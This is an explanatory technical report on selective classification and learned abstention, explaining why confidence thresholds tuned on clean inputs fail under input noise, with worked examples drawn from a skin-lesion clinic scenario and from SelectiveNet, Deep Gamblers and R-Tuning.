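# Learned abstention under input noise: why trained refusal boundaries fail when inputs change

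## What is learned abstention, and what counts as noise?

Learned abstention is a machine-learning system's trained ability to withhold an answer that is likely to be wrong or that the input does not support. It matters where a mistake does more harm than a delay, as in medical diagnosis or driving, because a person can take over the doubtful cases. Researchers also use the terms "classification with a reject option", "selective classification" and "selective prediction". The work goes back to the 1950s, when engineers wanted machines to read printed characters.

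Suppose a clinic uses a neural network to sort photographs of skin lesions into moles, melanomas and keratoses (harmless growths). The network gives each photograph a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Photographs that score 0.80 or more are labelled automatically, and the rest go to a dermatologist. The clinic chose 0.80 by testing the system on sharp pictures, where this threshold led to few mistakes and left the dermatologist a manageable number of photographs. Then the camera's sensor ages and the pictures turn grainy. A dermatologist could still identify most of the lesions, but the network will probably make more mistakes. The patients' safety depends on whether its scores fall below 0.80 for the photographs it now gets wrong.

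Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, describe the same division of labour between a medical system and its doctors. They also point out that most earlier methods assume the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training data, which excludes cases like the ageing camera.

### Predictor, selector and threshold

A selective classifier is a pair $(f, g)$, where the predictor $f$ assigns a label to an input $x$ and the selector $g$ determines whether to output it. If the confidence score $s(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, then $g(x) = 1$ and the classifier outputs the label. Otherwise, $g(x) = 0$ and the classifier outputs "don't know". A designer may train $f$ and $g$ together or add a selector to a network that is already trained.

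In most image classifiers, the confidence score comes from the last layer, which produces one unbounded number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides each result by their total, giving positive numbers that sum to 1. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 for mole, melanoma and keratosis become roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The softmax response rule uses the largest of these, here 0.84, as the confidence score.

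The softmax formula does not guarantee that its values are true probabilities, though they look like them. Doubling the three logits leaves "mole" on top but raises its softmax value from 0.84 to 0.98. Liang and colleagues identify this sensitivity to scale as a weakness of softmax scores. For many purposes it does no harm. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) observe in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that a confidence score need not be a true probability as long as it ranks inputs the model gets right above those it gets wrong.

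Two numbers describe how a selective classifier performs on $n$ labelled examples. Coverage is the share of inputs that it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i), \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)\, g(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i)}$$

where $y_i$ is the correct label and the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

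Suppose the clinic tries ten photographs. The network labels seven correctly, with scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.91, 0.84, 0.76 and 0.70, and three wrongly, with scores of 0.88, 0.61 and 0.52. Moving the threshold gives these results:

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Risk with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.65 | 8 | 1 | 80% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
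| 0.80 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 16.7% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 4 | 0 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, made this trade-off the central object of the theory. In this example, risk rises from 12.5% to 16.7% when the threshold goes from 0.65 to 0.80, although one would expect it to fall steadily as the system answers less. This happens because the stricter threshold discards two right answers but keeps a wrong one, whose score of 0.88 is higher than those of three right answers.

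The last column comes from a bound that *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses as a standard of comparison. If a classifier is right on a share $a$ of all inputs (here 0.7), a perfect ranking would put all the right answers first. The risk would then be zero up to coverage $a$ and $1 - a/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. The gap between this ideal curve and the real one is the extra risk caused by imperfect scores.

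Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and it labelled about 93.5% of the validation images correctly. They used half of those images to set abstention thresholds and the other half to check them. With a threshold chosen for an error rate of 1%, the network answered 78.6% of the check images and got 0.92% of its answers wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.86% wrong. The error rates stayed close to their targets because both halves came from the same clean source.

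A designer must choose a point on the curve. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to do this: set a maximum tolerable risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum tolerable coverage and minimise risk. The oldest approach instead assigns a loss to each outcome.

### Chow's rule and the true chance of error

We can assign a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a right one and $c$ to an abstention, with $c$ below 0.5. If the most probable label has probability $p$ given the input, answering with it has a chance of error of $1 - p$, which is also its average penalty. The average penalty is lowest if the system abstains whenever $1 - p$ is at least $c$. This is Chow's rule, named after the engineer C. K. Chow. For example, if the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for a mistake, the system should answer only when it has more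 than an 80% chance of being right.

The $p$ in the rule is the true probability of the label given the input, and a network provides only an estimate of it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) shows that applying the rule requires knowing only which label is most probable and whether its probability exceeds $1 - c$. At $c = 0.2$, true probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both exceed 0.8. An error in the estimate is harmful when it changes which label ranks first or moves that label's score across $1 - c$.

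Noise can do both, because it changes what an appearance is evidence for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every 100 lesions include 10 melanomas and 90 moles, and that a ragged border is a sign of melanoma. With the good sensor, nine of the melanomas and one of the moles show a ragged border. A lesion that looks ragged is then a melanoma with probability 0.9, so the chance of error is 0.1, and at $c = 0.2$ the system should answer "melanoma". The failing sensor adds grain, which makes smooth edges look ragged. All ten melanomas and 30 of the moles now appear to have ragged borders, so a lesion that looks ragged is a melanoma with probability only 0.25. The best guess is now "mole", but its chance of error is 0.25, so the system should abstain. A network trained on sharp pictures may still give these lesions a 0.9 probability of melanoma, in which case it will answer "melanoma" every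 time and be wrong in three cases out of four.

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, set out to recognise characters spoiled by poor printing or by noise in the reading device, and worked through the case of additive Gaussian noise, random disturbances that follow the bell curve. Chow assumed that the noise statistics were known, so the resulting system, which could reject characters, was optimal for that noise. Someone who runs a selective classifier for years does not know what the future noise will be.

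Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections if the estimated probabilities contain errors, and they proposed a separate threshold for each class. The ten photographs illustrate this on a small scale. At $c = 0.2$, Chow's rule would set the threshold at 0.80 if the scores were true probabilities. That threshold gives one error and four abstentions, for a total loss of 1.8, while a threshold of 0.90 gives six abstentions and no errors, for a total loss of 1.2. Ten photographs are too few to show that the scores are not true probabilities, but the same difference per photograph over ten thousand would be enough.

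It is hard to decide how to weigh errors against abstentions. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where it is hard to say how many needless alarms are as bad as one crash. This is one reason why most work on neural networks reports risk and coverage and leaves the weighting to the user.

### Four kinds of change in the input

People use "noise" loosely for anything that makes an input worse or stranger than the training data. Four things can happen to the clinic's photographs, and not all of them require the same response.

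Grain and blur are corruptions, which change the input but not its correct label. Experimenters usually apply them at increasing levels of severity. A good system should still answer most of the time under mild corruption, because the lesion is still visible.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. For example, the clinic starts to treat older patients and photographs more weathered skin, but the correct answer for a lesion of a given appearance does not change. Liang and colleagues define the term more broadly, as any change in the inputs that keeps the correct labels within the known set, a definition that also covers corruption. The narrower definition is worth keeping because it distinguishes covariate shift from cases like the ragged borders, where grain also changed the correct answer for a given appearance.

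Someone may also photograph a burn. The network can output only "mole", "melanoma" or "keratosis", so abstention is the only correct response. This is semantic shift, in which inputs belong to none of the training classes. Liang and colleagues call it "label shift", a term many statisticians reserve for a change in how often each class occurs.

Evidence loss is the removal of information that the answer depends on. If a flash reflection covers the lesion in a photo, even the best dermatologist would do worse. In Rabanser and Papernot's terms, evidence loss adds to the irreducible error, which remains even for a perfect classifier because the input does not determine the label. They distinguish this from error that arises when inputs differ from the model's training data and that better training may reduce.

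As grain in a picture increases, it goes from hiding nothing important to hiding the whole border, with no obvious point at which corruption becomes evidence loss. This makes it hard to judge a system that abstains more as noise grows. The system may be responding correctly to pictures that no one could read, or it may be giving up on pictures that a person would find easy, and the abstention rate alone doesn't show which.

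Liang and colleagues argue that an unfamiliar input is not the same as one the classifier gets wrong. A large body of research on out-of-distribution detection takes roughly the simpler approach of declining whatever looks unfamiliar, mostly with semantic shift in mind. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would accept familiar ones that the classifier gets wrong. If it flagged every grainy photograph, it would also reject those the classifier still gets right.

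### Noise in the labels

This report is about noise in the inputs, but much of the literature on abstention and noise is about mistakes in the training labels. When Charoenphakdee and colleagues test their method on "noisy-labeled" data, the inputs are intact but some of the labels are wrong, as when a photograph of a melanoma is labelled "mole". The "noise-free" in the title of El-Yaniv and Wiener also refers to labels, because they assume that some rule available to the learner gives the correct label for every input. A method that learns well from mislabelled photographs may be no better than others at handling photographs from a failing camera. Evaluating evidence for "noise-robust" abstention therefore requires checking which kind of noise the experimenters added.

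### Abstention in words, and two ways to fail

A language model has no fixed list of classes and may have no separate selector, but it can abstain by writing "I don't know". Coverage and selective risk still apply once someone has sorted the replies into answers and abstentions, though the sorting is not always easy. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) allow for partial abstention, in which a model declines but still offers a guess. Errors are also harder to define when output is open-ended. For image-captioning systems, Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, count a caption as correct if its similarity to a reference caption meets a cut-off.

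A model may abstain because it is uncertain that its answer would be correct, or refuse a request because the answer might cause harm, even if it could answer perfectly. Wen and colleagues count both as abstention, but their formal definition uses one function for the model's confidence and another for human values.

A system that abstains can fail by answering what it should have declined, or by declining what it could have answered. At a threshold of 0.80, the clinic's system makes both errors on its ten photographs. It gives a wrong label that scored 0.88, and it unnecessarily sends the dermatologist two photographs whose correct labels scored 0.76 and 0.70. Selective risk counts only the wrong label. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that rejecting every input trivially achieves zero risk, so a system judged by selective risk alone would look safest if it never answered. Madhusudhan, Madhusudhan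 and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, accordingly define the ability to abstain as withholding answers under uncertainty "without compromising performance". Wen and colleagues report that training language models on examples of abstention can make them decline too much.

The ageing camera could cause either a threshold failure or a ranking failure in the clinic's system. If grain lowers all the scores together, the old threshold sends the dermatologist hundreds of photographs that the network would have labelled correctly. This is a threshold failure, and a lower threshold would fix it. If the scores stay high on photographs that the network now gets wrong, the mistakes reach patients. When those wrong answers score higher than the right ones, no threshold can separate them, which makes it a ranking failure.

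## How is a network trained to abstain?

The clinic's network takes its confidence scores from a softmax layer not trained for abstention. This is the simplest method, and it works well. Since 2019, several groups have instead trained networks to abstain, using a separate output or an extra class. Developers of language models do something similar when they replace answers in the training data with "I don't know". These methods train networks to abstain for different reasons, and those reasons limit what can trigger abstention later.

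### Ordinary training and a threshold

A classifier normally learns by adjusting its weights to minimise the average cross-entropy loss over its training images. The loss for an image $x$ is $-\log p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the softmax value of the correct label $y$. When the network gives a lesion 0.84 for "mole" and 0.11 for "melanoma", the loss is 0.17 if the lesion is a mole and 2.2 if it is a melanoma.

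No training image has "abstain" as its target, so the scores come to reflect uncertainty only indirectly. Suppose the training set contains many lesions that the network cannot tell apart, and 70% of them are moles. The average loss on this group is lowest when the network gives "mole" a score of 0.7, which is also the true chance that a lesion in the group is a mole. But a large network may be able to tell the lesions apart by memorising each picture, and it can then lower its loss further by pushing the score for each picture's label towards 1.

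Someone must then choose the threshold, and the images they use to set it affect how often the network abstains. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, set a softmax-response threshold on the CIFAR-10 training images so that the network would answer 80% of them. With no noise added, it answered only 68.0% of the test images, presumably because its scores were higher on the images it was trained on.

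Their remedy is to score $n$ fresh images, which need no labels, and to place the threshold so that a share $c$ of them passes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true coverage then lies within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of $c$. With 2,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 3 percentage points. The bound holds only if later images come from the same source as the fresh ones, so the clinic would lose it when the camera ages.

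### SelectiveNet

Geifman and El-Yaniv wanted training to take into account that the network would not have to answer everything. They compare this to an exam on ten topics in which students may choose five questions. A student who studies only the five easiest topics may do better than one who studies all ten.

SelectiveNet has a shared body of layers that turns the image into a list of features, and three output "heads" that take those features as input. The prediction head $f$ outputs the label. The selection head $g$ outputs the confidence score, a number between 0 and 1. The auxiliary head $h$ also predicts the label, but only during training.

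For a target coverage $c$, the first part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{(f,g)} = r + \lambda \max(0,\; c - \phi)^2$$

Here $r$ is selective risk and $\phi$ is coverage. Both use $g$ as a fractional weight on each image instead of a yes-or-no decision. The risk averages a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, because optimisation needs gradients and a count of errors has none. The second term is a squared penalty for coverage that is too low. Geifman and El-Yaniv set $\lambda$ to 32.

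Suppose four photographs have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.2, and the target coverage is 75%. If the selection head gives all four a weight of 1, the selective risk is 0.7. Lowering the fourth photograph's weight to 0 reduces the risk to 0.2, and coverage is 75%, so there is no penalty. Rejecting the third photograph as well would reduce the risk to 0.15, but coverage would drop to 50% and the penalty would add 2.0. Of these three options, rejecting only the fourth photograph, which has the highest loss, gives the lowest total of risk and penalty.

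At the start of training, the network has no useful features, so an image's high loss may come from the random initial weights, and the network may wrongly treat the image as hard. Geifman and El-Yaniv explain that without the auxiliary head, SelectiveNet would focus on a fraction $c$ of the training set before it had learned accurate low-level features, and would tend to overfit the wrong subset. The auxiliary head has an ordinary loss $\mathcal{L}_h$ over all the images, so the shared body learns from every image. The full objective is $\alpha \mathcal{L}_{(f,g)} + (1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}_h$, with $\alpha = 0.5$ in their experiments.

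On CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 0.86% at 80% coverage, compared with 1.05% for softmax response on a separately trained ordinary network. At 90% coverage, the error rates were 2.43% and 2.89%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the two methods had the same error rate at 95% coverage, and SelectiveNet's was slightly lower at lower coverages.

A network may not need to be trained for the coverage at which it will be used. Geifman and El-Yaniv also adjusted the thresholds of trained networks to reach other coverages. A network trained for 90% coverage and then restricted to 80% had an error rate of 0.79%, no worse than the 0.86% of the network trained for 80%.

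The selection head learns which images are hard only from their losses during training. Training also differs from use because $g$ is a soft weight in training, so an image can count for 0.4 of an example, whereas in use the system either answers or abstains. *Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks* (2022) addresses this with a standard method for training networks that make yes-or-no choices. It adds random noise to the selection head's outputs and passes them through a softmax whose "temperature" falls during training, until the result is practically 0 or 1. This makes training more like use, but the selection head still learns from the same losses on the same images.

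### An extra class for abstaining

Another approach keeps a single output layer and adds an extra class to it. A lesion classifier then has four outputs that sum to 1: mole, melanoma, keratosis and abstain. No photograph is labeled "abstain", so the loss function has to be designed so that using that output can lower the loss.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, took their loss from the theory of betting. A gambler divides a stake among the horses in a race and may hold some of it back. Money on the winner comes back multiplied by a payoff $o$, money on the others is lost, and money held back keeps its value. The loss is the negative logarithm of what the gambler has left:

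$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\big(o\, p_y(x) + p_{\text{abs}}(x)\big)$$

Here $p_y$ is the output for the correct label and $p_{\text{abs}}$ is the abstain output. If the network assigns everything to "abstain", the loss is 0 whatever the label. Suppose instead that $o = 2$ and the network assigns 0.6 to "mole", 0.2 to "abstain" and 0.1 to each of the other labels. If the lesion is a mole, the loss is $-\ln(2 \times 0.6 + 0.2) = -\ln 1.4 \approx -0.34$. If it is a melanoma, the loss is $-\ln(2 \times 0.1 + 0.2) = -\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92$.

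Liu and colleagues proved that the payoff $o$ must lie between 1 and the number of classes. Below 1, holding everything back is always best, and above the number of classes, holding anything back never helps. Between these limits, a higher payoff favours answering.

For $o = 2$, if the most probable label has a true probability $p$ above one half, the average loss is lowest when the network puts $2p - 1$ on that label and $2(1-p)$ on "abstain". These ideal outputs are 0.8 and 0.2 at $p = 0.9$, and 0.2 and 0.8 at $p = 0.6$. If $p$ is one half or below, the network should put everything on "abstain". In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), the network answers when $o$ times its largest class output exceeds the abstain output. With the ideal outputs for $o = 2$, it therefore answers when $p$ is above two thirds.

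The ideal abstain output is therefore twice the chance of error. It would rank inputs in the same order as softmax response with true probabilities and contain no further information. Liu and colleagues point out that one can calculate the best rejection score from the class probabilities without training a network to produce it. They attribute the benefit of their loss to better internal features.

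On CIFAR-10, the Deep Gamblers network made 2.19% errors at 90% coverage, compared with 2.43% for SelectiveNet and 2.89% for softmax response, both quoted from the SelectiveNet experiments. Some of that lead comes from a better classifier, since the Deep Gamblers network made 6.12% errors when answering every input and the others made 6.79%. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) reached 1.93% with an abstain class and a running average of the network's own past predictions, which adds some information about how the network classified each image throughout training.

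A two-dimensional toy experiment by Liu and colleagues is only weak evidence that the method handles unfamiliar inputs, because the unfamiliar points lay on an extension of the border where the network had learned to abstain. The researchers trained a small network to separate two overlapping clouds of points, centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and then tested it on a third cloud centred on (5, −5), which is equally far from both. The network rejected the new cloud about as readily as the points on the border between the two classes. A network that abstained based on the entropy of its outputs, a measure of how evenly they are spread, rejected the new cloud only after rejecting most of the other points. A cloud at (5, 5), deep on one class's side, would be a harder test.

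#### The deep abstaining classifier

Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, also added a class, but for a different purpose. They wanted a network to set aside training images with unreliable labels. Their deep abstaining classifier has the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - p_{\text{abs}})\left(-\log \frac{p_y}{1 - p_{\text{abs}}}\right) + \alpha \log \frac{1}{1 - p_{\text{abs}}}$$

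The first term is cross-entropy over the real classes, scaled down as the network puts more on "abstain". The second is a price for abstaining, and $\alpha$ sets how high it is. Training raises the abstain output on an image when

$$\alpha < (1 - p_{\text{abs}})\left(-\log \frac{p_y}{1 - p_{\text{abs}}}\right)$$

Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and the abstain output is 0.2. If the output for the correct label is 0.08, the right-hand side is 1.84 and the network moves towards abstaining. If the output for the correct label is 0.72, the right-hand side is 0.08 and the network moves towards answering.

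Thulasidasan and colleagues then tested what triggered the network's abstentions. They smudged 10% of the training images in STL-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and gave the smudged images random labels. The trained network abstained on most of the smudged test images and on few others. When they showed it one of these images without the smudge, it gave the right answer. A map of the image regions that drove the output highlighted mainly the smudge in the smudged version and mainly the object in the clean one.

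They also gave random labels to all the training images of monkeys, without changing the images. The network then abstained on about 80% of the monkey images in the test set, which were also unaltered. In both experiments, it had learned to recognise a visible feature that went with bad labels, much as it would learn to recognise a class. Grain looks quite different from smudges, so there is no reason to expect a network that abstains on smudges to abstain on grain.

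The monkey images show one advantage of a trained abstain class. An ordinary network gave many of them a softmax score of 0.9 or more, and most of those confident answers were wrong. The deep abstaining classifier performed slightly but consistently better than softmax thresholds on this test set. Its training data contained a repeated cue that certain answers would be unreliable, and the test data contained the same cue.

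#### When abstention collapses

Early in training, almost every image is hard to classify, so a network can easily reach a low loss by abstaining on all of them. Liu and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a payoff below 6.3 from the start ended up abstaining on everything. They avoided this by using ordinary cross-entropy for the first 100 epochs (passes through the training set). The deep abstaining classifier also has a warm-up of this kind, and *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a similar delay in self-adaptive training.

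The deep abstaining classifier can also collapse in the opposite direction. Thulasidasan and colleagues argued that with a fixed $\alpha$ and long enough training, the abstention rate tends to either 1 or 0. It falls to 0 because the network eventually memorises even the random labels, which makes the loss on those images low and removes the benefit of abstaining. They therefore start $\alpha$ low after the warm-up and raise it steadily. This prevents the rate from reaching 1, but they report that it can still converge to 0.

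In *Generalizing Abstention for Noise-Robust Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, Moustafa, Elsafty and colleagues (2026) trained a network to label each pixel in images of cataract surgery, with 15% of the training labels corrupted. The abstention rate jumped after the warm-up and then fell to practically zero. When they added a penalty that pulls the rate towards an estimate, supplied in advance, of the share of bad labels, it settled at about 15%.

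The collapse matters less for learning from bad labels than it would for the clinic. At 25% label noise, the deep abstaining classifier still helped the network learn, scoring 60.6% on a measure of overlap with the correct regions, against 52.3% for ordinary cross-entropy. If a clinic relied on the abstain output to call a dermatologist, that output would almost never fire. The noise here was in the labels, but memorisation can reduce abstention in the same way wherever a high training loss is the signal to abstain.

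### Does the trained selector beat softmax response?

SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers networks still produce class probabilities, so one can ignore the selection head or the abstain output and use softmax response instead. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (Mishra, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the two scores on CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small photographs), ImageNet-100 (100 classes of larger photographs) and Stanford Cars (photographs classified by car model). The table gives the percentage of answered images that were misclassified.

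| Dataset | Coverage | SelectiveNet, own selector | SelectiveNet, softmax response | Deep Gamblers, own selector | Deep Gamblers, softmax response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 70% | 12.14 | 8.90 | 16.06 | 9.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 10.38 | 4.18 | 13.54 | 4.40 |
| ImageNet-100 | 70% | 8.27 | 8.45 | 18.92 | 9.57 |
| ImageNet-100 | 50% | 5.51 | 4.51 | 18.85 | 6.17 |
| Stanford Cars | 70% | 23.71 | 23.08 | 26.15 | 23.00 |
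| Stanford Cars | 50% | 15.53 | 15.43 | 21.76 | 14.42 |

Both columns in each pair use the same classifier, so the difference comes entirely from how the two scores rank its answers. On CIFAR-100 the gain is large for both methods. For SelectiveNet, the gain is mixed on ImageNet-100, where the trained selector is marginally better at 70% coverage. It is negligible on Stanford Cars, where the trained selector is slightly better at 40% coverage, with 12.47% errors against 13.01%.

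Deep Gamblers does worst on ImageNet-100. The network's error rate is 20.78% when it answers every image, and still 17.53% when it answers only the 10% that its abstain output ranks as safest. When softmax response is used to choose the images instead, the same network's error rate at that coverage is 2.00%. The abstain output therefore hardly ranks the images by risk of error, even when they are clean. This failure isn't inevitable, since Liu and colleagues had good results with the same kind of output on CIFAR-10. Mishra and colleagues were also testing a rival to their own method, and may have had less reason to tune it carefully.

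Mishra and colleagues take the idea of switching scores from *Towards Better Selective Classification* by Feng, Ahmed and colleagues. That paper proposed training a network with a method such as SelectiveNet or Deep Gamblers, then replacing its selector with softmax response. As Mishra and colleagues read it, these methods let a network express uncertainty but do not teach it which inputs are intrinsically hard.

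In the original SelectiveNet results, SelectiveNet beat softmax response, but Geifman and El-Yaniv ran softmax response on a separate, ordinarily trained network, whereas Mishra and colleagues compared two scores on one network. Both results can hold if the special training improves the classifier and the selector adds little. Error rates at full coverage, where selection plays no part, give this explanation some support. On CIFAR-100, the error rate was 22.27% for an ordinary network, 21.68% for SelectiveNet and 21.70% for Deep Gamblers.

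Mishra and colleagues blame the training signal. SelectiveNet's loss raises the selection score of images with a low training loss and lowers it for those with a high one. But a modern network may reach nearly 100% accuracy on its training images, leaving almost none with a high loss. A memorised image then has as low a loss as one the network would have got right anyway, so the selector has little to learn from. Softmax response depends on the same training, but it compares the evidence for each class in the new image and gives the image a low score when two classes have similar logits.

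Their own method, SYNC, adds to the SelectiveNet loss a third term that grows with the squared difference between the selection score and a power of the largest softmax value. On CIFAR-100 at 70% coverage, SYNC reduced the trained selector's error from 12.14% to 9.31%. The improvement comes from making the selector agree more closely with softmax response, whose weaknesses include the sensitivity to scale that Liang and colleagues describe. If the softmax values are too high on a grainy picture, a selector trained to copy them will probably be too confident as well.

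A selection head reads the same features as the classifier and learns from the same images, so it is not an independent check on the classifier. In several of these tests, it ranked clean images worse than the existing score did. Anyone relying on it under noise would need separate evidence that it works there.

### Teaching a language model to say "I don't know"

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Fine-tuning continues its training on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with correct answers. If every example ends in an answer, training teaches the model to answer every question, including questions about facts it never learned.

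*R-Tuning* (2023) changes the examples to match what the model knows. The procedure starts by putting each training question to the model before fine-tuning and comparing its reply with the correct answer. This splits the questions into those the model got right and those it got wrong. In the variant that refuses outright, R-Tuning-R, the target for question $x$ with correct answer $y$ is

$$t(x) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if the model's original reply matches } y \\ \text{"I don't know"} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

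Fine-tuning then lowers the usual loss on the target's tokens, $-\sum_k \log P(t_k \mid x, t_1, \ldots, t_{k-1})$. The main version of R-Tuning instead keeps the correct answer in every target and adds a statement of whether the model is sure, so the model can still learn the correct answers to questions it got wrong.

The experiments used three models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. On test sets of unanswerable questions, R-Tuning-R refused a very high share, while ordinary fine-tuning and the original models refused few. A model that refuses everything would also do well on these test sets. *R-Tuning* also reports accuracy on the questions the models chose to answer, which was higher for the larger models.

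Unlike SelectiveNet's signal, this one comes from testing the model before it has trained on these answers, so a wrong reply reflects missing knowledge rather than a failure to memorise the fine-tuning set. The split between known and unknown questions is still imperfect, because on a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guessing would place about a quarter of the unknown questions among the known ones, and the model would then learn to answer them.

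Refusal fine-tuning also builds the threshold into the model's weights. The share of "I don't know" targets affects how readily the model refuses, and a developer who finds it too cautious can't easily adjust this unless the system exposes the probability of a refusal and lets them set a cut-off on it. The training examples pair questions in their original wording with one model's success or failure. They don't include the same questions full of typing errors or with a key sentence missing, and testing is needed to find out whether the refusal behavior carries over even to clean questions on new subjects.

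### Inputs outside the training set

All these training losses are averages over a finite set of examples. Two networks that give the same outputs on those examples have the same loss, however much they differ on other inputs. If the clinic trains only on sharp photographs, two selectors that reject the same difficult lesions in those photographs fit the training data equally well, even if one rejects all grainy photographs and the other accepts them.

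The clinic could get either selector, depending on the network's architecture, its initial weights and the features that happened to be useful for sharp pictures. These influences are not random, and they may produce sensible behaviour on pictures that differ only slightly from the training set, but the clinic did not choose them with grain in mind. Its usual checks would not reveal a bad outcome, because both selectors would have the same risk-coverage curve and threshold on a validation set of sharp photographs. They would differ only once the camera began to fail, unless someone had already added grainy pictures to the training or validation data.

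## Why does a boundary that works on clean inputs fail on noisy ones?

The clinic may happen to get a selector with a hidden fault, but noise can also make a selector without one fail. The clearest example is a classifier whose confidence scores are exactly right on clean inputs.

### One number per photograph

Suppose the clinic's system reduces each photograph to a single number $x$, and that moles and melanomas are equally common. The values for melanomas follow a bell curve centred on +1, and those for moles follow one centred on −1. Both curves have a standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing the height of the melanoma curve by that of the mole curve gives odds of $e^{8x}$, so

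$$P(\text{melanoma} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-8x}}$$

The system answers "melanoma" when $x$ is positive and "mole" when it is negative. Its confidence score is the probability it assigns to the label it chose, which depends only on $|x|$, the distance from zero. The clinic wants at least 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1. The system therefore answers when $|x|$ is at least $\ln(19)/8 = 0.368$ and abstains between −0.368 and 0.368.

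Now the failing sensor adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to every $x$. Each class keeps its centre, but its standard deviation grows to $w = \sqrt{0.25 + s^2}$. The system still uses the old formula and the old threshold. If $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, the shares of inputs that it answers rightly and wrongly are

$$\text{right} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1 - 0.368}{w}\right), \qquad \text{wrong} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{1 + 0.368}{w}\right)$$

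Coverage is the sum of the two, and selective risk is the second divided by that sum.

| Noise $s$ | Coverage | Abstention | Selective risk | Error rate if it never abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 82% | 18% | 13% | 19% |
| 2 | 87% | 13% | 29% | 31% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 42% | 42% |

On clean inputs, abstention cuts the error rate to about a seventh. At noise 5, it barely changes the error rate, and the system answers more often than on clean inputs even though its answers are little better than coin tosses.

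The boundary fails on noisy inputs because the abstention band is only 0.74 wide. Weak noise moves some inputs into the band, so abstention rises at first. Stronger noise moves inputs all the way across it. For example, if noise shifts a melanoma's value from 0.6 to −0.6, the system classifies it as a mole with 99.2% confidence. Abstention peaks at just under 18% when the noise is about 0.84, then falls.

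At noise 2.7, coverage is back at 90%, the same as on clean inputs, but 34% of the answers are wrong. A clinic that monitored only how many photographs reached the dermatologist would notice nothing unusual.

### Threshold failure

With noise $s$, the true odds of melanoma are $e^{2x/(0.25+s^2)}$, which is $e^{1.6x}$ when $s = 1$. At that noise level, an input at the old threshold of 0.368 has a 64% chance of being labeled correctly, but the system still gives it a score of 95%.

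A rule adjusted for the noise level would answer at noise 1 only when $|x|$ is at least 1.84. It would answer 23% of inputs and get 2.4% of those wrong. At noise 2, the threshold would be 6.26, and the rule would answer about 0.6% of inputs. At noise 5, it would practically never answer. The adjusted rule abstains more as the noise grows, while the fixed rule eventually abstains less.

A system can learn something like the informed rule if its training data contain the noise. In *WisdomNet* (2026), a classifier with a reject option rejected more inputs as the experimenters added stronger Gaussian noise to its training data, and the reject rate passed 30% on some test data.

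The informed rule and the fixed rule give the same labels because the best dividing line stays at zero, but the fixed rule's confidence scores are wrong. *Multi-class Gaussian Process Classification with Noisy Inputs* (2020) reports a similar result from a one-dimensional test with three classes. A model that ignored the input noise made about as many errors as models that allowed for it, but its class probabilities were far from optimal near the boundaries between classes, which a check of the labels alone would have missed.

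This is a pure threshold failure. At any single noise level, the chance of being right rises with $|x|$, so the score still puts the inputs in the best possible order. Only the threshold needs to change, but raising it can't restore the clean performance, because the noise has destroyed information. A higher threshold only trades errors for abstentions. To get the risk back to 0.35% at noise 1, the clinic would have to require $|x|$ to be at least 3.2, and the system would answer only 2.5% of inputs.

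### Ranking failure

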